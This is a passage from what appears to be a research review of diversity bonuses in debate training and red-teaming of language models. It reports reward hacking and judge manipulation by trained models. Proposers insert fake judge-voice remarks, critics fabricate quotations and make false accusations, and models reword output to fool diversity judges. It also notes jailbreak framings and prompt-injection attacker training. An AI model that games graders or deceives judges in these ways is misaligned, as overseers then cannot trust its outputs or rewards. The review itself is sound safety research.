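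He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to resist each set of attacks, and tested it against three unfamiliar kinds. Under the strongest of the three, the model failed on 47.5% of test tasks after training on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on the less successful attacker's messages. Training on PISmith's attacks also gave worse results in two of three other comparisons, but each time by only one or two tasks out of 40.

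They attribute this to PISmith using a few strategies on more tasks. To investigate, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained attacks from another source. If an attacker kept discovering useful strategies, its score should have risen during training. The score for Wen and colleagues' method levelled off near 0.20 against one target and 0.35 against another. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two readings. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that bonuses based on wording caused the narrowing.

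In debate, a proposer that trains against thousands of versions of the self-selection objection could end up just as unprepared for the arithmetic one.

### Where a new style counts

In red-teaming, a change of style can expose a new weakness. Song and colleagues labelled the strategies in successful attacks on three commercial models and found that the models had different weaknesses. GPT-5-mini failed most often when the attacker presented a request as fiction, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions. An attacker that used only one framing would miss some of these failures, even if it pursued every harmful goal.

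A debate critic looks for defects in a claim, and those defects are the same however the critic words them, so a bonus for style would give it little reason to check the arithmetic. Such a bonus does make sense for Beutel and colleagues' attacker.

A new style might still change the verdict by making a sound refutation clearer. But a critic that tries many styles may also find one that makes the judge too ready to accept a refutation, which is a weakness in the judge rather than in the claim. Beutel and colleagues warn of the same problem in red-teaming, where an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the grader.

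The curiosity reward may have produced some examples of classifier mistakes. Hong and colleagues' attacker found 196 prompts to which a version of Llama 2 gave replies that a classifier labelled toxic. In the four examples selected for the paper's main text, the prompts are harmless questions and the replies are polite but confused. One reply denies that college football is a real activity. People reviewing red-teaming results can discard such cases before acting on them. In debate training, a similar mistake by the judge would reward the critic immediately and could teach it to use the same style against true claims.

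## What debate training runs and argument studies show

No published experiment seems to have given debaters an entropy or novelty bonus and then counted the distinct refutations they found, although a very recent one may exist. The closest evidence comes from debate training without such a bonus, which shows what kinds of argument a judge rewards, and from studies of how many distinct arguments language models produce.

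### Training against a weaker judge

The most detailed results come from a debate training study that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. The debating model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The debating model began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. Both debaters could reason privately before they wrote, and the judge saw only the finished solution and critique.

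For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer with no critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to win votes for wrong answers, often by inserting remarks in the voice of the judge or of an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. With a real critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, it peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between judging the proposer alone and knowing the answers:

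(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic, and one run with correct answers. The more useful result is that accuracy did not fall later. On tasks without an answer key, developers cannot see when a decline begins, so they cannot stop training in time.

Kenton and colleagues also matched debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of the run and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently. The matches showed no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared, although matches between versions so close together could miss a slow cycle.

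A critic may stop improving early because it has settled on a few familiar objections, which an exploration bonus is supposed to fix, but another experiment suggests that the judge may be the cause. The researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic with access to the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for stating correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

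If the judge is the obstacle, a bonus for new objections might achieve little, and rewording might help by finding a phrasing that the judge accepts. But a critic can detect that an answer is wrong without locating the mistake, for example by solving the problem another way and getting a different number. The experiment therefore does not show how many of the critic's failures came from a judge that could not be persuaded and how many came from the critic not finding a refutation.

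### What the critics learned to say

Late in the main training runs, the critic mostly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, or picked at ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The judge found the first kind of objection convincing, while the second won a few votes but rarely a majority.

In one published transcript, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic, limited to 100 words, correctly replied that no such numbers could produce the claimed minimum. The judge checked this and ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic attacked a correct solution to a logarithm problem, accusing the proposer of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

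Many critiques were less sober. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues describe a critic that pointed out real mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They found that training produced the same behaviour whether the prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, or to make the strongest case against the proposer. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

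The critic became worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic easily swayed the judge, routinely making up quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Its valid critiques narrowed almost entirely to copying errors.

Letting the proposer answer the critique raised this judge's accuracy nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached without a rebuttal. But the proposer used its extra turn to write in capitals and accuse the critic, so the improvement did not come from either side arguing more civilly.

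A side experiment suggests why such tactics spread so easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, models rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the training set. The gap was smaller for models rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest, as an intuition, that a judge has similar weaknesses from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

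The same difference would put the drug critic's arithmetic at a disadvantage. Calling a flaw catastrophic could win votes against thousands of claims, so training has thousands of chances to reinforce it. Dividing 10 by 50 defeats one claim, and checking percentages in general defeats only some. A novelty bonus that compares only rollouts for the same claim would not detect that the critic had called a flaw catastrophic in response to every previous claim.

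### A critic that changes sides

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project that found a more extreme version of this behaviour. The debaters, copies of the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, debated solutions to competition mathematics problems from an easier collection. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer form of the debate, the proposer and critic each spoke twice, and the critic spoke last.

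The proposer's accuracy rose during training, and with this judge it ended higher than in a run without a critic. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, usually calling it incomplete or inadequate. In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree with the solution in its first reply and then call it incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond. A stronger judge delayed these habits but didn't prevent them.

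A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because the training algorithm compares each solution with others to the same problem. The judge therefore only has to favour correct solutions slightly. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but their average reward is still higher than that of wrong ones, so training makes them more likely.

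The reported curves come from a single random seed, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues also note that the other team's Qwen model had already mastered most of the easier problems, which they think led that team to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own debaters, by contrast, still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

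Neither project describes an exploration bonus, although Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm and do not publish its full details. The critics seem to have learned rhetoric simply because the judges voted for it. A bonus for new wording might make this worse by rewarding every new way of calling a solution inadequate. It might instead push the critic away from an overused formula, and perhaps towards a real objection. We can't tell from these runs which would happen, because nobody repeated them with a bonus.

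### The limit on words

In preliminary runs with no length limit on critiques, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer replies. It won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits, though the critic was more aggressive at 150.

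Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit may also suppress substantive critiques, so the judge could miss subtle flaws. They did not measure how often this happened. In the drug example, the limit would favour the arithmetic error over the objection about patients' choices, which takes longer to argue. Other claims may have no short refutation.

A word limit would also reduce what a critic could earn by rewording. Suppose every ten words of a critique include one place where the critic can choose among ten equivalent phrases. The choices in a 100-word critique can contribute up to 10 ln 10, or 23 nats, of entropy, and those in a 1,000-word critique can contribute 230. If λ = 0.01, the largest possible entropy bonus from rewording is 0.23 for the short critique and 2.3 for the long one. The second figure is more than double the reward for winning every vote. (This is an original calculation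 with invented inputs.)

The researchers have a reasonable defence of the critic's bad behaviour. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they mostly do not care what the critic says as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case as forcefully as possible whatever the truth. On this view, five forceful versions of one objection do no harm if the judge reaches the right verdict, but their argument does not address refutations that the critic never makes.

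It is also unclear how much a trained critic adds. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two sides must learn together. But they also cite a study that imitated training by choosing the best of several sampled critiques. In that study, having a critic improved accuracy, though optimising it added little.

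### More evidence, but little refutation

An earlier experiment shows that debate training can improve verdicts even when refutation seems to contribute very little. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model defended opposite answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read the story and saw only the passages that the debaters quoted.

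After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. An opponent may therefore discourage some kinds of repetition.

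However, counting quoted words does not show how many different points the quotes support. To test how much the debaters' replies to each other mattered, Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches for both answers from models that never saw each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for real debates. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. The judge apparently gained most from seeing evidence for both answers side by side.

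In the paper's example transcript, both debaters begin their second speech by claiming that the other has misinterpreted a character's words. This opening resembles a refutation, but it fits almost any dispute about a story. Changing the character's name would make it look slightly new each time.

The debaters were small models arguing for answers the researchers had assigned them on a reading task, so the result may not apply to a proposer and critic arguing about mathematics. It does mean that better verdicts are weak evidence of better refutations, so a study of exploration bonuses would have to examine the objections themselves.

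### Different categories, the same advice

Another way to preserve variety is to reserve places for different kinds of argument. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for the best examples in each of several categories instead of the best overall. They evolved the short instructions that told the debating model how to argue, rather than training the model itself. The debates were again about stories that the judge could not read.

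The researchers chose seven categories by hand: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. Each began with five instructions, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You lie". In every generation, the instructions competed in debates, and the algorithm removed the less successful half of each category, except in the inept category, where it removed the more successful half. A language model wrote replacements based on the survivors. The researchers prompted it to stay within the category, but the paper describes no separate check that it did.

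The paper prints examples of how the deception category evolved. The category's original instructions included inventing data, lying, exaggerating one's qualifications and falsely claiming that everyone agrees. By generation 20, all five places in the category held nearly the same advice to present oneself as a leading authority and describe one's achievements, and most also recommended stressing a broad consensus. This advice would fit equally well in the authority or social proof categories. The published examples cover only deception, so they do not show whether the same advice also took over those two categories.

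Despite this, the evolved instructions scored higher on embedding diversity, with an average cosine distance of 0.366, compared with 0.296 for instructions that a model wrote from the original examples without competition. Length may explain some of the difference. In one run, instructions in the rationality category grew from about 10 words to more than 200, so the evolved set mixed very short texts with very long ones. An average over all the instructions can also stay high while one category fills with near-copies.

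In one run, deception overtook rationality during the last two generations. Like the critics in the mathematics debates, these debaters could win votes with claims that had little to do with the question. Still, Reedi and colleagues found that instructions that did better in debate also led the judge to the right answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure comes from a run with ten questions and includes the deliberately inept instructions, which could account for much of the correlation.

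### Asking for different arguments

Five places for deception are of little use to a model with only one deceptive idea, so it helps to know how many arguments models can produce when asked for variety. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays by people with essays by five leading language models. The human essays were written for 195 *New York Times* debates on questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness.

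The researchers compared arguments instead of wording. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged how much it overlapped with others on the same question. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs. Their agreement on whether two arguments overlapped substantially was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model agreed with each of them on 93% of pairs. This is much better agreement than Reimers and colleagues got from experts rating the similarity of arguments, though a main argument is a broader category than a refutation class.

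When the prompt did not ask for variety, only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique in small samples from the same debate, compared with 65.3% of people's. All five models answered the cleanliness question by defending basic hygiene and criticising an excessive pursuit of sterility. This comparison used one representative argument from each model, so it mainly shows that different companies' models resemble one another and is weaker evidence of how often a single critic would repeat itself.

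Kim and colleagues then asked each model to write a set of essays that varied as much as possible in central claims, supporting arguments and structure. The share of unique main arguments ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. But each model's essays typically covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. Gemini had a much higher share of unique main arguments than Claude (82% against 58%) but covered only slightly more of the human arguments (55% against 50%).

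A model can therefore offer many really different arguments and still miss ones that someone else would have raised. Together, the five models covered 74% of the human arguments, including 98% of those made by several people but only 68% of those made by just one. If refutations follow the same pattern, a critic with a diversity bonus would be most likely to miss the unusual ones, which the judge is also least likely to think of alone.

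Many of the models' extra arguments did not match any human argument. Some may have been good arguments that the few human writers happened not to make, but Kim and colleagues did not assess whether they were sound. In a debate over a factual claim, by contrast, an objection that nobody else has raised may be a discovery, or the model may have made it up.

The models' supporting arguments varied even less. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' points under the ordinary prompt and 22.9% when the prompt asked for variety. People more often cited a specific case or a concrete remedy, while the models tended to use general principles and hedged statements. A critic with this habit might object that observational studies can be misleading but overlook the numbers in the study being debated.

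Automatic evaluators may reinforce the habit. Kim and colleagues gave six evaluators essays with common arguments and essays with unique ones. All six favored the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates. This may sometimes be justified, since an argument can be common because it is good, and these questions had no correct answer. But a debate judge with the same tendency would favor the familiar objection about patients' choices over a rarer one of equal strength.

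### Ideas or wording in creative debate

In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (September 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues had five copies of a model write responses to a creative task, read one another's work and revise. Another copy then chose the best response. The copies cooperated instead of competing for a verdict, and the researchers did not train them, so the study does not show how training models to debate competitively affects the variety of their ideas.

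They repeated this process several times for each task and measured how much the final responses varied. For wording they used 1 − Self-BLEU. For meaning they used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set from the similarities between their embeddings:

exp(−tr(K̄ ln K̄))

Here K̄ is the matrix of cosine similarities divided by the number of responses, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For five responses, the score ranges from 1, if their embeddings are identical, to 5, if they are completely dissimilar.

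Rewording can raise the Vendi score without adding a new idea. If any two differently worded critiques have a similarity of 0.8, as in the earlier determinant example, five wordings of the self-selection objection would score 1.94. Three exact copies of that objection and two of the arithmetic refutation would score only 1.37, although they contain two ideas instead of one.

On argumentative essays, one model scored 1.52 when it wrote alone and 1.47 after ordinary debate, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated measurements. Nguyen and colleagues then gave each copy of the model a fixed way of thinking, such as analytical, emotional or practical, and showed it only the two responses least like its own. The score rose to 2.24, and the wording became more varied. Some of this increase could reflect new ideas, because a practical writer may notice different things from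 an emotional one, but some could equally come from restating the same idea in a different tone.

People judged the modified method's responses more varied on 35 of 40 tasks, but these judgements do not show how many ideas the responses contained.

The paper also includes a purported proof that responses can vary between sessions only if the copies keep disagreeing within each session. This conclusion does not follow. If all five copies adopted the first one's essay, they would end in complete agreement, but the results would still vary between sessions as much as essays by a model working alone. Similarly, a critic could settle on one objection in each debate and still raise different objections across debates on the same claim.

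Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future work could train models with a reward for staying different from one another throughout a debate. Training a proposer and critic this way would come close to the missing experiment. But if the reward used embedding distance, the drug critic could again earn it by changing its tone.

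## Rewarding distinct ideas directly: classifiers, labels and judges

A designer could reward only changes of idea, not changes of tone, but this requires a way to decide which critiques share an idea. Researchers have used a trained classifier, labels that the model declares for itself, and a larger language model that sorts each group of rollouts. All three are meant to reward H(C), the variety of classes, without rewarding variety of wording.

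A hypothetical example makes these methods easier to compare. The drug critic writes eight critiques, and five win. Four of the winners make the self-selection objection in different words, and the fifth points out the arithmetic error. The other three critiques make three unrelated objections and lose. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0.

### A classifier trained on people's judgements

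Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to decide whether two responses to a prompt are equivalent. Their method, DARLING, scores each of n responses by the share of the others that the classifier calls different, and multiplies this by the quality reward r:

reward(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) × (number of responses judged different from yᵢ) / (n − 1)

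In the drug group, each self-selection critique differs from four of the other seven critiques and earns 0.57, while the arithmetic critique differs from all seven and earns 1. If the classifier wrongly labels the four rewordings as separate ideas, all five winners earn 1. Multiplying also has the drawback described earlier, that a critic earns nothing for stating the decisive refutation in all eight rollouts.

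Li and colleagues trained the classifier for open-ended prompts on human labels from a benchmark called NoveltyBench, whose annotators had labelled pairs of responses to 1,100 prompts. Training used 1,000 of these pairs, and the classifier matched the human label on 78% of the rest. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse when prompted to make the same judgement.

The labels for the mathematics classifier came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rather than from people. The classifier reproduced 89% of Llama's labels on 200 held-out pairs of solutions, but people may have labelled some of those pairs differently. Llama also had loose instructions, which were to call two solutions different if they shared a general approach but differed meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps. Under this rule, a critic that computes 10/50 and one that computes 40/50 might count as having two ideas.

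DARLING still did much better than a bonus based on wording. For comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of a response's four-word runs that appeared in no other response. These are averages over four mathematics competitions for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Four-word runs | 22.5% | 54.5% |
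| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The model with the four-word bonus often earned it by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. DARLING avoided most of the harm from such tricks, but the researchers did not count solution approaches, and pass@k can rise without new approaches.

On open-ended prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.28 distinct responses per prompt before training, 2.08 after plain GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 2.95, 2.31 and 4.26. However, these counts come from NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier built from the same human labels as DARLING's, so the two classifiers probably share some mistakes.

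One published example shows how hard borderline cases are to judge. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says no reasoning is needed. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model names three shops in four answers and adds several lines of reasons to each. It names Bellroy twice, and Li and colleagues count those two answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. Different reasons can also make two refutations distinct, but only if they point to different defects or would need different replies.

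Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, retested DARLING on another 8-billion-parameter model to compare it with their own method. They sampled 64 responses to each NoveltyBench prompt. The DARLING model's responses fell into an average of 20.5 distinct groups, compared with 18.1 for the untrained model, a difference within the margin of error. Quality rose, but the average embedding distance barely changed, from 0.123 for the untrained model to 0.117 for the DARLING model.

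This result is closer to the original study's than it looks, because the 8-billion-parameter model there also ended only slightly above where it started. DARLING seems better at preserving variety than at increasing it. Albalak and colleagues did not train a model on quality alone, so their test can't show how much loss of variety DARLING prevented. They found that DARLING shifted writing style further from the untrained model's than either of the other two methods they trained, towards long and heavily formatted answers. The quality reward may have caused some of that shift.

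### Labels that have to match the content

A model could instead state which strategy it is using. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, models write programs for optimisation problems such as routing and scheduling. Each response begins with one of three labels: calling an external solver, writing an exact algorithm, or searching heuristically for a good solution. A successful response then earns a bonus for a rare label:

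bonus = −ln p / ln N

Here N is the number of successful responses in the group and p is the share of them with the same label. A failed response earns no bonus.

Suppose the drug critic had to label its critiques this way. If it labels the four self-selection critiques "study design" and the fifth "calculation", the first four each get a bonus of 0.14 and the fifth gets 1. If it then changes only the label of one self-selection critique to "calculation", which is even easier than rewording it, that critique's bonus rises to 0.57 and the real calculation critique's bonus falls to 0.57.

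Zhang and colleagues anticipated this trick, so they check every label against the response with simple rules. A program labelled as solver-based must call a solver, and mentioning one in the explanation is not enough. A response labelled as heuristic search must contain some sign of a heuristic method and no solver call. If the label fails the check, the response gets no diversity bonus, and they exclude it from the calculation of p so that it can't distort other responses' bonuses.

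The rules are stricter for solvers than for the other two strategies, where keywords in the explanation count as evidence. A model might therefore move an exact algorithm into the heuristic category by describing it with terms such as "local search". Zhang and colleagues present relabelling as a theoretical possibility. Their ablations test the bonus but leave the check in place, so they don't show how often models would cheat without the check.

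The label bonus seems to help. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@8 was 58.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 61.5% with the label bonus added, and 62.3% with a further bonus for unusual running times. When the researchers varied the balance between the two bonuses, pass@8 stayed between 60.9% and 62.3% whenever the label bonus had any weight, and fell to 59.0% without it. Pass@1 varied by about 2.5 points with no clear pattern, so small differences in it mean little.

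The running-time bonus is harder to earn through rewording, because changing comments or variable names doesn't affect a program's speed. Adding an idle loop would, but Zhang and colleagues report that the bonus did not lead to slow programs.

Checked labels would transfer to debate only in part. A solver call is easy to find in code, but a rule that detected calculations by looking for a percentage would accept "The 30% figure is wrong because the patients chose their own treatment", which contains no calculation. Fixed categories also miss refutations the designer did not foresee and merge different refutations that share a category. A critic that moved from self-selection to a faulty measure of deaths would still be criticising study design, so it would earn nothing extra. But some check is better than none. Reedi and colleagues describe no separate check in their persuasion experiment,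 and the deception category filled up with advice about posing as an authority.

### Dividing the credit within a cluster

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind DIVER, uses a larger model to sort the rollouts. For example, a 72-billion-parameter model judges the rollouts of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model reads all eight solutions to a problem and groups them by high-level strategy, with instructions to ignore differences in sub-steps and implementation.

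Plain GRPO subtracts the group's average from each rollout's reward, as described earlier, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which Hu and colleagues divide by the size of its cluster:

advantage = (1/f^α) × (r − μ)/σ

Here f is the number of rollouts in the cluster, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid division by zero.)

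In the drug group, five of eight critiques win, so μ is 0.625 and σ is 0.484. The unweighted advantage of a winning critique is (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = 0.775. With α = 1, the results are:

| | Plain GRPO | Judge finds one cluster of four | Judge splits the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each self-selection critique | 0.775 | 0.194 | 0.775 |
| The four together | 3.10 | 0.775 | 3.10 |
| The arithmetic critique | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

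If the judge groups the refutations correctly, the new one gets as much credit as all four copies of the old one combined. If rewording leads the judge to put the four copies in separate groups, each gets four times as much credit as it would have in a single group, and the adjustment has no effect.

A partial mistake can do more harm. Suppose the judge groups three of the self-selection critiques but separates the fourth because it is a limerick. The three get 0.258 each and the limerick gets 0.775. Training would then favour any style that the judge mistakes for a distinct idea, an incentive that plain GRPO doesn't create.

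The adjustment also applies to losing rollouts. Three losers with different strategies each get the full penalty of −1.29, but three that share a strategy get −0.43 each. A critic's first failed attempt at a new objection could therefore receive three times the penalty of a failed attempt at a familiar one. The formula favours a rare strategy once it succeeds, but does little to protect one that still needs practice.

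Hu and colleagues summarise their results as the area under the pass@k curve, AUC@K, which is roughly the average pass@k for all values of k from 1 to K. For a 7-billion-parameter model, AUC@64 was:

| Test | Untrained | Plain reinforcement learning | Uniqueness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
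| Medical cases | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

The gains are clear in mathematics and small elsewhere. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the method also beat two methods that encourage token-level exploration, though in physics it beat the better of the two by only 0.004.

They also compared the models' solutions with published human methods for 20 hard AIME problems. For each problem, they measured the share of human methods that appeared among each model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same share on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five known methods, while the untrained model used two.

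This is encouraging because people made the comparison, and they compared methods instead of wording. But a model can cover more methods simply by getting more answers right. Suppose that 5% of a model's correct solutions use a rare method. If the model solves the problem in 20% of attempts, the method appears at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time. If it solves the problem in 60% of attempts, that rises to 62%, even though its mix of methods hasn't changed. (These are original calculations with invented inputs.) A comparison with plain reinforcement learning, which also raises accuracy, would have helped separate the two effects.

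### When a judge's clusters became the reward

Lee and colleagues tried a similar reward and got the opposite result for coverage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the in-loop judge, clustered the smaller model's correct solutions by approach, and these clusters determined the training reward. GPT-5.2, which had agreed well with human labels, was the held-out judge and played no part in training.

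Each correct solution earned a bonus that shrank as the size n of its cluster grew. The researchers tested bonuses of 1/n, 1/√n, and a smoothed version of 1/√n that falls more slowly. They added the bonus through DIVER's training method. The table gives approach coverage (Cov@16) according to each judge, and single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench.

| | Held-out judge | In-loop judge | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
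| Before training | 2.30 | 2.03 | 15.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 | 27.8% |
| 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 | 29.7% |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 1.50 | 1.79 | 29.4% |
| 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 | 29.5% |

By the held-out judge's count, all three rewards left the model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. Over the course of the 1/√n run, coverage fell by 38% as measured by the held-out judge but by only 18% as measured by the in-loop judge. The held-out measurement started higher and dropped below the in-loop one within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce solutions that only the in-loop judge classifies as different.

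Some gap between two judges is normal, so plain GRPO is a useful baseline. Its coverage fell by 22% according to GPT-5.2 and 16% according to Qwen, a gap of 6 points, compared with 20 for the 1/√n reward. The larger gap supports their explanation. But even on the in-loop judge's scores, the three rewards did not do much better than plain GRPO, ending between 0.05 below and 0.08 above it.

Part of the lost coverage may also have come from faster learning. The models with judge rewards were more accurate than the plain GRPO model, whose own coverage fell to 1.45 when longer training raised its accuracy to 31.4%. Interpolating linearly between the plain model's two results gives a coverage of about 1.6 at 29.5% accuracy. By this report's own rough estimate, ordinary progress in training explains perhaps half of the lost coverage.

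Chance is a less likely explanation. Over three runs of plain GRPO, coverage averaged 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and all three models trained with judge rewards scored at least two standard deviations below that average. Scores from the second held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 5, would be a better test, but the published comparison doesn't include them for these three models. The omission matters because Claude's scores for textual DIVER showed almost none of the loss that GPT-5.2's scores did.

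### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results differ less in accuracy than in variety. All three judge rewards in Lee and colleagues' experiment raised pass@1, and two raised pass@32. If they had reported only those scores, their experiment would have looked like a modest success. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues had a held-out judge count approaches among a fixed number of correct solutions. If they had, they might have found the same decline in variety.

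The judges differed too. Hu and colleagues used judges of 32 to 72 billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter model that activates only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Lee and colleagues report no check of the Qwen judge against human labels. A weak judge would be easier to fool and would make the reward noisier. That noise could prevent the model being trained from learning to diversify, even if it never learned to cheat.

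Model size is another possible explanation. The judge-reward experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model, whereas the other studies used models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. However, a larger model could do better or worse, for the reasons given earlier. Lee and colleagues say that experiments at other sizes are needed to test whether their result generalises.

How each bonus enters the training update may matter as much. Suppose all eight solutions to an easy problem are correct and use the same approach, but the judge mistakes one for a new approach. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero before the adjustment and stays zero after it, and the misjudged solution gains nothing.

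If the bonus is instead part of the reward, the odd one out gets a slightly higher reward than the other seven. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny because the rewards are nearly equal, so the odd one out gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, however small the bonus is. This advantage is more than three times the 0.775 that a winning critique received in the drug group. On easy problems, a model could therefore get its largest updates for confusing the judge.

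Li and colleagues removed this division from DARLING because it magnifies small differences between noisy rewards. When they kept it, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 3.35 distinct responses instead of 5.49. Lee and colleagues trained with GRPO, so the division may have made their rewards easier to exploit. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it can't be the full one, because Zhang and colleagues kept the division and still improved pass@8 using labels that were checked.

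### Audits, rotating judges and spot checks

A held-out audit has the best evidence of any safeguard a debate designer might add. By comparing two judges, Lee and colleagues found a decline that was only partly visible in the training reward. Albalak and colleagues likewise measured embedding distance with a different model from the one used in training. Such audits are also cheap. Lee and colleagues spent about $7 per trained model to sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems.

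An audit detects a problem but doesn't correct it. It also becomes less useful if designers keep adjusting the bonus until the held-out score improves, because they are then optimising against the held-out judge too, though more slowly. For the drug critic, a sensible audit would compare the judges' scores throughout training and treat a widening gap as a reason to read the critiques.

None of these studies tested rotating judges, which has been proposed because a trick that works on one judge should fail on the others. Suppose that, in the drug group, training picks one of three judges at random and only one of them is fooled into splitting the four self-selection critiques. Each critique then gets an average advantage of 0.39, which is less than it would get from the fooled judge alone but still twice what it would get if no judge were fooled.

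A stricter rule would count two critiques as different only if all three judges agree. This restores the correct figure of 0.194 but rejects more new ideas. If each judge independently misses 10% of real differences, the rule will reject about 27% of them. It also does little to prevent mistakes that the judges share, such as counting solutions as different because their notation differs, which GPT-5.2 did under a simple prompt.

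A stronger judge should be affordable, at least for small experiments. A 100-step run in Lee and colleagues' set-up produces about 102,400 rollouts, and sorting them all at the price they paid for auditing would cost around $75. Training needs quick answers, which cost more than the slow batch requests they used, but the total would still be modest.

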